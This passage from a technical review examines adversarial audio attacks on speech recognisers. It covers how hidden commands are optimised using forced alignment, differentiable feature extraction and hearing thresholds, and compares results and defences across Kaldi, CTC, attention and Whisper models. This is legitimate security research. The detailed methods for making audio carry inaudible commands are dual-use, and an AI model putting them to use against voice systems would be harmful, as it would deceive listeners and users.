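With the equal split, the attacker has to turn three frames of hiss into a vowel. The second list avoids this by assigning all the hiss to the Z, which it already resembles.

Schönherr and colleagues found such lists with forced alignment, an algorithm that comes with Kaldi. Developers use it in training, when they know what a speaker said but not when each sound begins and ends. The attacker runs it on the original recording with the target sentence in place of the true one, and it returns the timing that best fits those words to the recording. Sometimes no alignment exists for a recording and target, so the attack uses the equal split instead. Carlini and Wagner had to complete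 a first attack on DeepSpeech to get an alignment, but an attacker can get one from Kaldi before the attack starts.

### Building the front end into the network

With the list fixed, the loss is the usual cross-entropy, added up over the frames:

ℓ = − Σₜ log P(sₜ | x + d)

Here sₜ is the target state listed for frame t. A frame adds 4.6 to the loss if the network gives this state a probability of 0.01, but only 0.1 if the probability is 0.9, so most of the remaining loss comes from the frames that are still wrong.

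The gradient of this loss reaches the network's input, but that input consists of features and not of audio. Earlier attackers had altered the features and then tried to reconstruct a sound that would produce them, with audibly distorted results. Schönherr and colleagues instead rebuilt Kaldi's feature extraction as four extra layers in front of the network, each with a simple derivative:

1. Cut the audio into frames and multiply each sample by a fixed window value w(n). The derivative is w(n).
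2. Apply the Fourier transform, a weighted sum of the samples with fixed coefficients. The derivative is the coefficient.
3. Compute the squared magnitude a² + b² from the real part a and the imaginary part b. The derivatives are 2a and 2b.
4. Take the logarithm. The derivative is one divided by the squared magnitude.

The attack multiplies these derivatives by those of the network, following the chain rule, and uses the result to change the waveform directly at each iteration. The rebuilt layers compute the same features as before, so the recogniser's accuracy doesn't change.

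The last two steps also affect where the noise goes, because together they make a feature's sensitivity inversely proportional to the amplitude. The same change moves the feature ten times as much at a frequency with a tenth of the amplitude. Plain gradient descent therefore tends to add noise in the quiet parts of the spectrum, where the speech does not mask it.

### A brake on audible noise

Hearing thresholds counteract this. They rest on the same masking effect that Qin and colleagues later used against Lingvo, and Schönherr and colleagues took them from MP3 compression. If H(t, k) is the threshold at time t and frequency k, and D(t, k) is the noise's current level there, the remaining margin is

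margin(t, k) = max( H(t, k) − D(t, k) + λ, 0 )

where λ is the number of decibels by which the attacker lets the noise exceed the threshold. The attack rescales the margins to values between 0 and 1 and multiplies the gradient by them, along with a second factor that depends only on H. With λ = 20, noise that lies 10 dB below the threshold has a margin of 30 dB and can still grow quickly. At 15 dB above the threshold the margin is 5 dB, and from 20 dB upwards the noise at that point gets no further change.

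This attack uses audibility to shrink the gradient steps, whereas Qin and colleagues added it to the loss as a penalty. λ is therefore a soft limit, since a single step can overshoot it and a change at one frequency also affects neighbouring frequencies.

### What each step contributed

Schönherr and colleagues attacked Kaldi's standard recipe for the Wall Street Journal collection, which has more than 80 hours of read newspaper sentences for training and a dictionary of over 100,000 words. They built up the attack in stages on 70 test recordings from ten speakers, with 500 iterations each. "Excess noise" in the table is how far the perturbation exceeded the hearing thresholds on average.

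| Version of the attack | Target WER | Excess noise |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split, no hearing thresholds | 1.43% | 11.62 dB |
| Equal split, thresholds with λ = 20 | 64.29% | 7.04 dB |
| Forced alignment, thresholds with λ = 20 | 36.43% | 5.49 dB |

The crudest version already reached the target almost perfectly, so a poor alignment barely hinders the attack when the noise can be loud. A later run without thresholds, apparently with forced alignment, did no better, with a target WER of 2.14%. Alignment becomes important once the thresholds rule out most changes to the sound. Forced alignment then removed over two fifths of the errors and also made the noise quieter.

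The choice of λ matters even more. For speech, the target WER after 500 iterations was 11.07% with λ = 40 and 138.21% with λ = 0.

The paper's headline figure, success "in up to 98% of cases", comes from a more generous test. At each of three values of λ, Schönherr and colleagues ran 100 attacks on speech and 100 on music, drawing recordings and targets at random and allowing up to 5,000 iterations. Only an exact match counted as a success. The best result was two failures in 100, on speech with λ = 40, and the worst was nine, on music with λ = 0. Even the strictest setting therefore usually worked, but every extra iteration adds some noise. Among successful attacks, the mean SNR was 21.76 dB with λ = 20 and 19.38 dB with λ = 0. Without thresholds it was 15.88 dB, close to the 15.32 dB of CommanderSong, another attack on Kaldi, which hides commands in music.

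### How much text, and in what kind of sound

The random test also excluded pairs with more than six target sounds per second of audio, because dense targets had failed more often in an earlier experiment. That experiment ran 200 attacks at each rate. The target WER was lowest at about four sounds per second. It rose clearly at faster rates and did not improve significantly at slower ones. The twelve sounds of "winter is coming" would therefore fit best into a recording of at least three seconds, although a speaker can say them in about one. Longer targets had also required louder perturbations on DeepSpeech.

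Music hid the noise better than speech. Without thresholds, the excess noise after 500 iterations was 4.92 dB in music and 10.11 dB in speech, and it was also lower in music at every value of λ. Which of the two gave the more accurate attack depended on λ. With λ = 40 the target WER was 13.89% for music and 11.07% for speech, while with λ = 10 it was 60.07% for music and 92.69% for speech. Schönherr and colleagues recommend music or birdsong to an attacker who can choose, because in a speech recording the perturbation also has to obscure the original words.

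Attacking a ten-second file with 500 iterations took less than two minutes on an ordinary six-core processor, while the first attack on DeepSpeech took about an hour per recording on a graphics card. The attacks used different optimisation procedures and stopping conditions, so the difference in time is weak evidence about how the two recognisers compare.

### What listeners noticed

In a first listening test, 22 people sat in a soundproofed room and typed what they heard in 21 clips. Some clips were unaltered, some had a hidden command, and some contained only the perturbation. The listeners' word error rate was 12.59% on the unaltered clips and 12.61% on the altered ones. None of them was a native speaker, and the newspaper sentences were difficult. Nobody understood any part of a hidden command or recognised speech in the isolated perturbations.

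A second group rated the sound quality of altered clips from 0 to 100 while able to compare them with the original. The 27 listeners whose results counted rated attacks that used hearing thresholds significantly higher than attacks that didn't, but they usually still preferred the original. Someone who can compare the two versions will often notice a difference, much as Qin and colleagues found for Lingvo.

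### Playing the attack through a room

A loudspeaker, a room and a microphone change the sound before it reaches the recogniser. In *IMPERIO*, Schönherr and colleagues simulated this by adding a layer in front of the feature extraction that convolves the audio with a room impulse response, the pattern of echoes that a single click would leave in the room. Every ten steps, the attack draws a new random room, with walls between 2 and 15 metres long and a reverberation time of up to one second, so the perturbation is not fitted to the echoes of any particular room.

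In a real laboratory with moderate reverberation, 5 of 20 altered speech recordings produced the exact target, and the average target WER was 42.2%. With the strongest reverberation, none of the 20 succeeded, but two succeeded when the attack simulated longer echoes. Computing the attack for ten seconds of audio took about 80 minutes, and four times as long with the longer echoes. The added noise was also much louder than in the attack on files.

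Schönherr and colleagues conclude that simulating random rooms works better than adapting the simulation to the actual laboratory. The error rates support this conclusion, at 42.2% for random rooms and 65.0% for the adapted simulation when the recordings were speech, with smaller differences for music and birdsong. But across the three kinds of sound, each version had 6 exact successes in 60 recordings. An attacker needs only one recording that works, so the number of exact successes is at least as relevant as the error rate.

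### Do the HMM and the lexicon protect the system?

An attack cannot make Kaldi output a word that is missing from its lexicon, such as an invented name, however loud the perturbation is. The lexicon has more than 100,000 words, though, so few useful commands are missing. The HMM also sets a minimum length for the audio, because each state takes up at least one frame. In the example above, "winter is coming" needs at least 36 frames, or 0.36 seconds. DeepSpeech, which uses CTC, needs only 16 frames for the same 16 characters, but its frames are twice as far apart, so its minimum is only slightly shorter, at 0.32 seconds.

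The restriction to valid word sequences also corrects errors, which can help the attacker or protect the original sentence. Suppose the attacker's target includes the word "winter", and most of its frames favour the correct states but five still favour a wrong one. A greedy CTC decoder might print a wrong letter there, but Kaldi's search still returns "winter" if no other word fits the remaining frames. At the start of the attack, the same restriction protects the original sentence when only a few frames are disturbed. The language model also affects the result, since an improbable target sentence needs a larger lead in the frame scores.

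The HMM and the lexicon also help the attacker by giving an explicit target for every frame. The attacker can look up the target's sounds, align them to the frames, and adjust the audio to match them, as in an ordinary classification problem, without differentiating the search. *VenoMave* (Aghakhani, Schönherr and colleagues, 2020) uses the same approach to alter part of the training data instead of the recording, so that a hybrid recogniser trained on it would output, for example, "nine" when a certain speaker said "eight". It also starts from a list of states, one for each frame. If "nine" has three states and lasts six frames, there are ten possible lists. *VenoMave* uses the pattern most common in real recordings of the word, because the HMM is more likely to decode it correctly. The attack had a success rate of 86.67% on spoken digits after altering an average of 0.17% of the training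 data.

Without hearing thresholds, the attack by Schönherr and colleagues reached a target WER of 1.43%, which suggests that the HMM and the lexicon are no serious barrier to an attacker who can add audible noise. It is unknown whether they make a quiet attack harder, because Schönherr and colleagues attacked only the complete system, not the same acoustic network without the HMM and the lexicon.

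### A hybrid system with a gradient all the way through

*Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition using Joint Adversarial Fine-tuning* (Joshi, Kataria and colleagues, 2022) attacks a system that is hybrid in the same sense as Kaldi, rather than a joint CTC/attention model. A Conformer network gives probabilities for each frame, and a search graph in the open-source toolkit K2 turns them into words. The system differs from the earlier Kaldi one in its training loss, which compares the correct transcript's score with the combined score of competing transcripts. K2 can differentiate this loss all the way back to the waveform. An attacker can replace the correct transcript with the target sentence and needs no forced alignment.

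Joshi and colleagues attacked 100 LibriSpeech recordings with targeted PGD, using targets of similar length to the original sentences. With seven iterations the target WER stayed above 90% at every loudness they tried, and the recogniser would have looked safe from chosen transcripts. With 500 iterations it fell to 40.71% at a peak limit of 0.01 and to 16.47% at 0.1, a level that they call very perceptible. (The limits appear to refer to a scale on which the loudest possible sample is 1.)

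They then tested several defences, always against an attacker who knew the defence and could compute gradients through it. The table gives the results for 500 iterations. All the defended versions also add a little random noise to the input.

| System | WER without attack | Target WER, limit 0.01 | Ground-truth WER, limit 0.01 | Target WER, limit 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4.53% | 40.71% | 97.81% | 16.47% |
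| Random noise only | 4.78% | 16.37% | 101.41% | 17.19% |
| Recogniser trained further on attacked audio | 4.97% | 91.07% | 68.84% | 10.03% |
| Denoising network trained on attacks, recogniser unchanged | 5.70% | 100.05% | 25.40% | 93.23% |

The last row shows the strongest defence. A second network cleans the audio before it reaches the recogniser, and Joshi and colleagues trained it against fresh attacks on the two networks together. This added roughly one percentage point to the error rate on clean speech. At the lower limit, the attacker's sentence no longer appeared in the transcript, and about three quarters of the spoken words were recognised correctly. At the higher limit, the attacker still failed to produce the target sentence, but the transcript was mostly wrong.

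Random noise should make an attack harder, yet at the same limit the target WER was 40.71% without noise (first row) and only 16.37% with it (second row). A perturbation that works despite random noise would probably work without it too, so the attack on the undefended system most likely missed the best perturbation available. The step size may be part of the reason. Each step was a fifth of the limit, so at a limit of 0.1 a single step changed a sample by 0.02, twice the quieter attack's entire limit. Some of the remaining error therefore probably comes from the coarse search and not from the hybrid design.

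Newer attacks mostly target other recognisers. *Towards the Transferable Audio Adversarial Attack via Ensemble Methods* (2023) describes a shift of attention towards commercial recognition services, whose inner workings the attacker cannot see. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) includes several sizes of Whisper among its targets, and *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) tests Whisper and two CTC models. Three non-exhaustive searches of arXiv for work from 2023 to 2026 found no new white-box perturbation attack on a hybrid system.

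## Is an attention decoder harder to attack than CTC?

An attention decoder usually takes more noise or more optimisation steps to attack than CTC when both use the same kind of encoder. The difference is often small, though, and some of it probably comes from attacks that stopped before finding the best perturbation. When the encoders differ, CTC can be harder to attack. The attacks compared here use a separate perturbation for each recording, and nearly all are white-box.

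### Two decoders on one encoder

The cleanest comparison comes from Olivier and Raj, who used two pretrained attention models from SpeechBrain, an open-source speech toolkit. One has LSTM layers, which read a recording step by step and carry a memory forward. The other has Transformer layers, in which every position can draw on all the others. SpeechBrain's developers had trained both models with an extra CTC loss on the encoder, so each encoder could produce a transcript without the attention decoder. Olivier and Raj removed each model's decoder, applied CTC decoding to the encoder's output, and treated the result as a separate recogniser.

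The Carlini-Wagner attack ran for 5,000 steps on each of 100 LibriSpeech recordings. The target was whichever of three fixed sentences was closest in length to the original. None of the models used an external language model.

| Encoder | Decoder | WER without attack | Success rate | Target WER | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | attention | 5.02% | 66% | 16.98% | 14 dB |
| LSTM | CTC | 6.15% | 91% | 4.63% | 23 dB |
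| Transformer | attention | 4.11% | 100% | 0% | 37 dB |
| Transformer | CTC | 5.88% | 100% | 0% | 40 dB |

With the LSTM encoder, attention was clearly harder to attack than CTC. The attack failed on 34 recordings with attention and 9 with CTC, and the noise had about 20% of the speech's amplitude with attention and 7% with CTC. With the Transformer encoder, the attack succeeded every time on both decoders, and the noise had 1.4% of the speech's amplitude on one decoder and 1% on the other. This 3 dB difference is hard to interpret because the SNRs also changed by up to 3 dB when Olivier and Raj ran Qin and colleagues' attack on the same set of models.

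The type of encoder mattered far more than the type of decoder. Switching from LSTM to Transformer layers made the necessary noise 23 dB quieter for attention and 17 dB quieter for CTC. In the attention models, the decoder also changed from LSTM to Transformer layers, so the 23 dB reflects both changes. Switching from attention to CTC made the noise only 9 dB quieter with LSTM layers and 3 dB quieter with Transformer layers. The LSTM model with CTC needed noise 14 dB louder than the Transformer model with attention, even though CTC was easier to attack when the layer type was the same. Olivier and Raj also found that untargeted perturbations made for the LSTM encoder with CTC gave the attention model on the same encoder a WER of 121%, which suggests that these attacks mainly exploit the encoder.

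The main weakness of the design is that the CTC recognisers were taken from attention models, so their encoders were trained for both decoders. An encoder trained for CTC alone might behave differently. It is also unclear whether the average SNRs include failed attacks. If they do, the 14 dB for the LSTM attention model partly reflects perturbations that stayed loud because the attack failed.

### Robust model or weak attack?

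Olivier and Raj suspect that gradient masking, which they call gradient obfuscation, explains the attention models' apparent robustness. The decoder makes an attention model deeper than its encoder alone, so the gradient has to pass through more layers to reach the waveform. In a very deep network, the gradient can be too unreliable for an attacker to find a quiet perturbation even when one exists, and a better search could still find it.

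Their evidence comes from two attacks on the Transformer. Under untargeted PGD, the attention model had a lower WER than its own encoder with CTC, so it seemed more robust. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which works better on difficult optimisation problems, then reached 100% on both with very little noise. If the attention decoder had made the model truly robust, this attack should have been less effective against it too.

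The explanation fits the LSTM models less well, because the Carlini-Wagner attack failed on a third of the recordings for those models. Which encoder was easier to attack also depended on the attack. PGD did more damage to the LSTM models, while Carlini-Wagner needed far less noise for the Transformers. Olivier and Raj describe this inconsistency as harder to explain and leave it open.

Another of their experiments helps test for gradient masking, although they do not use it this way. They ran a genetic attack, which needs no gradients and so cannot be stopped by masking. It keeps a population of candidate perturbations, scores each one by how badly the recogniser does on the correct transcript, and builds the next generation from the best. At an average SNR of 20 dB, the attack raised the WER of the LSTM models by 20 percentage points with attention and 18 with CTC. For the Transformers,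 the increases were 17 and 15 points. The attention models therefore did slightly worse than CTC, as one would expect if their advantage under PGD came from masking. However, the attack was weak and untargeted, so these results are little evidence of how hard it is to make either decoder output a chosen sentence.

### The attention decoder gives way more slowly

Das and Chau (2022), in *Hear No Evil*, compared the decoders on a Conformer, an encoder that mixes attention layers with convolutions. They started from a public joint CTC/attention model and fine-tuned it on about 260,000 English recordings from Common Voice, by speakers with US or Indian accents. The training loss was

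training loss = λ · ℓ_CTC + (1 − λ) · ℓ_att

Setting λ = 1 trains only the CTC output, and setting λ = 0 trains only the attention decoder. Each value of λ produced a separate model, with the same architecture and starting point but different final encoder parameters.

To recognise speech, a joint model adds up the scores from both outputs:

joint score = μ · score_CTC + (1 − μ) · score_att

The attacker minimised a weighted sum of the CTC loss (weight μ) and the attention loss (weight 1 − μ), both computed on the target sentence. In most runs μ equalled λ. The attack used targeted PGD on roughly 1,000 test recordings, with a step size of 0.05 and a limit of 2.0 on the perturbation's total size (the square root of the sum of its squared samples). A perturbation can reach this limit in 40 steps, so the attack spends most of the run improving the perturbation's shape at roughly the maximum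 loudness.

Das and Chau call the limit extremely strong but don't report an SNR. A five-second recording whose typical sample is 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1 has a total size of about 14, so a perturbation of size 2 would give an SNR of roughly 17 dB and be audible to many listeners.

| Training | Recognition | 500 steps | 1,000 steps | 1,500 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTC only | CTC | 37.53% | 15.19% | 8.99% | 7.14% |
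| attention only | attention | 93.35% | 72.31% | 57.57% | 49.79% |
| both, equal weights | both, equal weights | 61.55% | 37.49% | 26.09% | 20.40% |
| both, equal weights | attention | 99.95% | 81.29% | 68.45% | 63.29% |

The percentages are target WERs, so lower values mean a more successful attack. The attack on CTC came closer to its target after 500 steps than the attack on attention did after 2,000, so the attention decoder was much harder to attack with the same number of steps.

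The attack on the attention decoder had not converged when Das and Chau stopped it at a target WER of 49.79%. The WER had fallen by almost eight percentage points over the last 500 steps, whereas the attack on CTC had nearly levelled off. These results show that attention is slower to attack, but not whether a longer attack could produce the target with a perturbation of this size.

The choice of targets may also have made the attention decoder look harder to attack. Das and Chau wanted target sentences that shared few words with the originals, so they used a lorem-ipsum generator, which produces placeholder text, traditionally in garbled Latin. An attention decoder predicts each token partly from the earlier ones, so one trained on English should give "dolor sit amet" a very low probability, while CTC should be less affected. With ordinary English targets, this reliance on earlier tokens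 could help the attacker and the gap might be smaller, but nobody has repeated the experiment with such targets.

The two models also differed in ordinary accuracy, with a WER of 20.85% for CTC and 16.62% for attention on unaltered speech.

### How a CTC output can decide a joint transcript

One might expect a second output to act as a check on the first. In Das and Chau's results it did the opposite, as the joint model with equal weights was much easier to attack than the attention model. The scores explain how this can happen. Suppose that they are logarithms of probabilities, and that an attack has changed them as follows:

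| Transcript | CTC score | Attention score | Joint score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| original sentence | −40 | −1 | −20.5 |
| attacker's target | −2 | −15 | −8.5 |

The attention decoder still gives the original transcript more than a million times the probability of the target. The model outputs the target anyway, because the CTC output favours the target over the original by an even larger factor. When the two scores are added, the one with the larger difference between transcripts determines the result, so an attacker who controls one output can override the other.

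Das and Chau suggest that CTC is prone to such extreme scores because of its "peaky" behaviour. A trained CTC model typically gives the blank a probability near 1 at most positions and marks each token with a short spike. An attacker who moves the spikes would get very confident scores for the target. Das and Chau did not test this hypothesis by measuring how peaky their models were or checking whether less peaky models are harder to attack, and they list methods for reducing the peaks as future work.

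Their other joint models don't fit neatly with the idea that CTC is the weak point, because the model that gave CTC less weight was easier to attack. After 2,000 steps, the target WER was 19.22% with a CTC weight of 0.3 and 36.99% with a weight of 0.7. Das and Chau conclude that even a poorly trained CTC output with a low weight can overpower the decoder. But the weight changed in both training and recognition, so the experiment can't separate the effect of poor CTC training from the effect of CTC's influence on recognition. Each setting also seems to rest on a single fine-tuned model, so chance differences between training runs could account for part of the pattern.

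The most robust setting in the table used the CTC loss in training but not the CTC output in recognition. Its target WER was 63.29%, well above that of the model trained on attention alone. When Das and Chau also trained the encoder to distinguish US from Indian accents, the target WER rose to 67.04%. All three models use the same decoder design, so training alone changed the target WER by 17 percentage points.

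That advantage might not hold against a better attack. When the recogniser decoded without its CTC output, the attacker's loss also excluded it, because both used μ = 0. But the trained CTC output is still in the model, and its loss seems to help the optimiser, so a white-box attacker could minimise the joint loss and check only whether the attention decoder outputs the target. Das and Chau did not try this.

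*Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition* had earlier tested the reverse case, in which the recogniser used CTC but the attacker did not. The attack took a single gradient step using only the attention loss, and changed the features instead of the audio. On a set of public talks, the joint model's WER against the true transcripts was 89.1% when it decoded with attention alone and 89.9% when the CTC score counted for half. For a version of the model trained on attacked examples, adding the CTC score lowered the WER under attack from 63.3% to 56.8%, but it also lowered the WER without an attack from 19.6% to 16.9%. So adding a CTC score helped little against an attacker who ignored it, and Das and Chau's joint models did much worse than attention alone when the attacker took the CTC score into account.

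### Equal success from unequal limits

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* compares two complete recognisers trained on the same 960 hours of LibriSpeech. DeepSpeech 2 has convolutional and recurrent layers and outputs letters through CTC. The other, from the open-source toolkit Espresso, is a Transformer with an attention decoder. On unaltered speech, DeepSpeech 2 had a word error rate (WER) of 10.9% and the Espresso system had one of 4.4%.

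Under Qin and colleagues' attack, the target WER was 5.1% for DeepSpeech 2 and 4.0% for Espresso. These similar figures don't show that the two systems are equally hard to attack, because the team chose the settings separately for each system to get low target WERs. In the first stage, the initial limit on each sample of the perturbation was 0.01 for DeepSpeech 2 and 0.75 for Espresso, which is 75 times as high, a difference of 37.5 dB.

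The starting limits do not give the final loudness of the perturbations, because the attack lowers the limit each time it succeeds. The team published no final distortion for either system, but they mention that the perturbations made for Espresso were large. Espresso was therefore probably harder to attack, by an unknown amount. This would not show that attention was responsible, because the two systems also differ in their encoders, output symbols and size.

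### How label smoothing can hide a weakness

The same team also ran two simpler attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every sample by the full limit in a single step, in the direction given by the gradient. Their PGD attack took seven smaller steps. Both pushed the model towards a random target sentence but almost never produced it, so the team treated them as attempts to disrupt recognition.

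Espresso's standard training recipe includes label smoothing. Training normally pushes a model to give the correct token a probability of 1. With label smoothing, the target might be 0.9, with the remaining 0.1 spread over all the other tokens, which discourages overconfident predictions. The team retrained Espresso without label smoothing to see how much it contributed.

| Recogniser | Ground-truth WER, FGSM | Ground-truth WER, PGD | Target WER, Qin and colleagues' attack |
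|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 2 | 77.9% | 97.5% | 5.1% |
| Espresso with label smoothing | 65.3% | 22.6% | 4.0% |
| Espresso without label smoothing | 22.2% | 58.6% | 5.8% |

The FGSM and PGD columns are for a limit of 0.01. Under PGD, Espresso looks far more robust than DeepSpeech 2, with a difference of 75 percentage points. Removing label smoothing cuts the difference to 39 points, so almost half of Espresso's apparent advantage came from a training setting unrelated to the decoder's design.

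The protection from label smoothing is also doubtful. PGD, with seven steps, should normally do at least as much damage as the single-step FGSM, and it did for DeepSpeech 2 and for Espresso without label smoothing. With label smoothing, PGD did about a third of the damage of FGSM. This is a typical sign of gradient masking, in which the gradients point a multi-step attack in the wrong direction. It is weaker evidence than usual here, because both attacks aimed at a target sentence and not directly at a high error rate. The last column also points to gradient masking, since the strong attack succeeded almost equally well on Espresso with and without label smoothing. Label smoothing also made Espresso much more vulnerable to FGSM, so it did not make the model generally robust.

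Espresso's advantage under PGD disappears with louder noise. At a noise limit of 0.1, the ground-truth WER was 111.5% for DeepSpeech 2 and 97.3% for Espresso with label smoothing.

### Why random noise spoiled one attack and not the other

As a defence, the team added random noise to the altered recordings before recognition. The target WER then rose from 5.1% to 80.1% for DeepSpeech 2, but only from 4.0% to 24.7% for Espresso. On these figures alone, attention seems to make adversarial recordings more resistant to noise.

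The loudness of the perturbations is a simpler explanation, although the paper does not discuss it. The first stage of the attack limited every sample of the DeepSpeech 2 perturbation to at most 0.01, and the second stage could change it only in 25 very small steps. The random noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, so it was at least about as loud as the perturbation it was meant to drown out. The perturbation for Espresso could be many times louder, so the same noise would disturb it much less. Carlini and Wagner's perturbations for DeepSpeech also had to be louder to survive random noise.

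Results from recognisers trained on noisy speech give the explanation some support. Without noise at recognition, the attack's target WER was 82.6% on a noise-trained DeepSpeech 2 and 12.6% on a noise-trained Espresso. If these attacks used the original settings, the limit of 0.01 was too tight once DeepSpeech 2 had learned to ignore small disturbances, while Espresso's limit of 0.75 was still more than large enough.

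The noise did not bring back the spoken sentence in either case. The ground-truth WER stayed at about 100%, partly because noise at this level already harmed both recognisers on ordinary speech. (A vocoder, which rebuilds the audio from its features, worked better as a defence.)

### Attention models on both sides of CTC

Later studies of defences allow more comparisons because they also report how the undefended models did. In *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024) ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on four SpeechBrain models, with 300 adversarial recordings per model and up to 3,000 steps. In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) used the same attack with 4,000 steps on 100 LibriSpeech recordings and added Whisper, OpenAI's attention encoder-decoder. They trained or fine-tuned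 every architecture three times, each time at a different numerical precision (how finely the computer rounds numbers).

Both report the segmental SNR, which is the average of the SNRs of short stretches of the recording. Quiet passages pull this average down, so it cannot be compared with the SNRs of Olivier and Raj. A higher value still means quieter noise and an easier attack.

| Model | Success, 2024 | Segmental SNR, 2024 | Success, 2026 | Segmental SNR, 2026 |
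|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained wav2vec 2.0 encoder with CTC | 100% | 18.5 dB | 100% | 17.5 to 18.5 dB |
| Recurrent encoder with attention | 88.3% and 98.3% | 9.3 and 19.4 dB | 99% to 100% | 13.3 to 17.2 dB |
| Transformer with attention | 100% | 28.9 dB | 100% | 28.3 to 28.4 dB |
| Whisper | – | – | 92% to 100% | 26.3 to 31.9 dB |

The 2024 figures are for models trained without altered or noisy speech, and the 2026 ranges cover the three precisions. In both years the Transformer with attention was about 10 dB easier to attack than CTC, while most of the recurrent attention models were harder. In 2024 the attack also found its first working perturbation after an average of 19 steps on the Transformer, compared with 155 on CTC, so an attention decoder alone doesn't make an attack slow.

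Only the CTC model in SpeechBrain has a wav2vec 2.0 encoder, which had learned from large amounts of unlabelled speech. Comparing it with the other SpeechBrain models therefore changes both the encoder and the decoder, and neither study shows which of them matters. The same problem affects a Mandarin comparison in *DistriBlock* (Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer, 2023), between a Transformer with attention and a wav2vec 2.0 model with CTC. All 100 attacks on the Transformer succeeded, as did 99 of the 100 on the CTC model. The adversarial noise was quieter for the Transformer, with a segmental SNR of 31.9 dB against 22.2 dB for CTC, so attention was again the easier target.

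The recurrent attention models also show how much the result varies when the decoder stays the same. The two in the 2024 study differ by 10 dB, as large a difference as Olivier and Raj found between attention and CTC on the LSTM encoder. One outputs 5,000 word pieces and uses a Transformer as its external language model, while the other outputs 1,000 and uses a recurrent one. In the 2026 study, the three versions of one recurrent design span 4 dB. The version in the BF16 format, which stores numbers in 16 bits, had 17.2 dB, and its CTC counterpart had 17.5 dB. At the standard 32-bit precision, the attention and CTC versions differed by 5 dB.

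Training data have a similar effect. When Pizzi and colleagues trained the CTC model on recordings at slightly varied speeds, its segmental SNR under attack dropped from 18.5 to 14.1 dB, so it became harder to attack. When they also added background noise and echoes, the SNR rose back to 18.3 dB. More varied data should not cancel the benefit, so some of these shifts may be due to chance differences between training runs.

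Recurrent attention models were still harder to attack than CTC on German speech. In the 2026 study, segmental SNRs were 10.5 to 11.3 dB for attention and 19.0 to 20.0 dB for CTC, with a success rate of at least 97% for all of these models. The *DistriBlock* attack on an English recurrent attention model, using clips of at most five seconds, also succeeded 98% of the time. The 66% success rate that Olivier and Raj report for their LSTM model is therefore not inherent to the design, since shorter clips, other targets or a different training run can bring it close to 100%.

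These three studies are not independent. Pizarro and Fischer worked on all of them, and the 2023 and 2024 studies used attack code released by Olivier and Raj, so a flaw in that code would affect every study that used it. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) compare the decoders less directly in *Hearing the Unspoken*. They trained an attack against a CTC model and applied it unchanged to Whisper, which tests whether the perturbations carry over rather than how hard Whisper is to attack directly.

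### When an attack fails, how much of the target is lost?

An attention decoder can look harder to attack when measured by target WER than by success rate. One early wrong token can make the decoder get most of the target wrong, whereas with CTC the error usually stays local.

In 2026, Pizarro and colleagues computed perturbations for models running at 32-bit precision, then tested them on the same models running at 16-bit precision (FP16). The slight difference in rounding broke many of the attacks.

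| Model | Attacks that no longer gave the exact target | Target WER over all recordings | Word errors per failed attack (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTC | 28% | 6.38% | 23% |
| Recurrent with attention | 48% | 22.02% | 46% |
| Transformer with attention | 35% | 24.90% | 71% |
| Whisper | 72% | 79.48% | 110% |

The last column estimates the average target WER of a failed attack by dividing the overall target WER by the share of failures, which is fair if the targets have similar lengths. The attacks on CTC and on the Transformer had almost the same success rate, but the target WER was nearly four times as high for the Transformer. These failures come from rounding rather than an unsuccessful search, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. In Olivier and Raj's LSTM results, failed attacks missed roughly half of the target's words with either decoder.

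This matters most for Das and Chau, who measured only target WER. Some of the difference between their figures of 7.14% for CTC and 49.79% for attention may come from the attention decoder losing more words per failed attack, so the figures do not mean that attacks on attention failed seven times as often.

Ground-truth WER raises a similar problem in untargeted attacks, because a higher WER can reflect how a decoder fails rather than how easily it fails. *TransferBreaker* (2026) describes how Whisper, once disturbed, tends to repeat itself in loops or write fluent text unrelated to the audio. In one example, it transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a late train as a subtitle credit and a thank-you for watching. Loops can keep adding words, and Whisper's WER on attacked Arabic recordings reached 164.2%. CTC models mostly replace or drop words. Their WER can also exceed 100% if they break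 single words into several fragments, but the damage stays near the disturbed part of the recording. Not every attention decoder behaves like Whisper. In the single-step attack on the joint CTC/attention model, substitutions far outnumbered insertions and deletions, and loops were rare.

### What the comparisons support together

Only two studies (Olivier and Raj; Das and Chau) compare the decoders on encoders of the same design, so they provide the strongest evidence. In both, the attention decoder was harder to attack within the allowed number of steps and amount of noise. A better attack might still close the gap, because there were signs of gradient masking in one study, and the attack in the other was still improving when it ended.

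The other studies limit how far this result extends. Across different encoders, either attention or CTC can be harder to attack, and changing the word pieces, the language model or the training run can affect the result as much as changing the decoder. Replacing CTC with attention may make a white-box attacker work longer or add more noise, but it has not reliably prevented the attack. On a Transformer encoder, the extra noise was only 3 dB.

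## How do transducers compare with attention models and CTC?

When an attacker must use one fixed noise for every recording (a universal perturbation), the attention decoder is by far the easiest of the three to attack, CTC is the hardest, and the transducer is in between. When perturbations were computed separately for each recording, Olivier and Raj found instead that attention was harder to attack than CTC. The only evidence found on transducers is a single experiment by Lu and colleagues, who searched for universal perturbations against all three designs.

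### One noise for every recording

The three recognisers use the same encoder design, a small Conformer with 16 layers. The encoders apparently don't share parameters, since each model is trained with its own loss. The transducer adds a one-layer LSTM as its prediction network, the attention model adds the same kind of LSTM with an attention mechanism, and the CTC model adds only an output layer. The models have between 8.9 and 10.4 million parameters each and share a vocabulary of about 1,000 word pieces.

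Lu and colleagues applied each four-second perturbation in two ways. In the first, they added it to the opening four seconds of the speech, cutting it to fit shorter recordings, and left the rest unchanged. In the second, they placed it before the speech, so the recogniser received four seconds of noise followed by a clean recording.

They computed the perturbations on LibriSpeech's 281,241 training recordings and tested them on 2,620 cleaner and 2,939 more difficult recordings not used in the optimisation. They limited loudness only to the range of 16-bit audio, because they wanted to find out whether such perturbations exist at all. The table gives success rates on the cleaner test set, with peak distortion in brackets.

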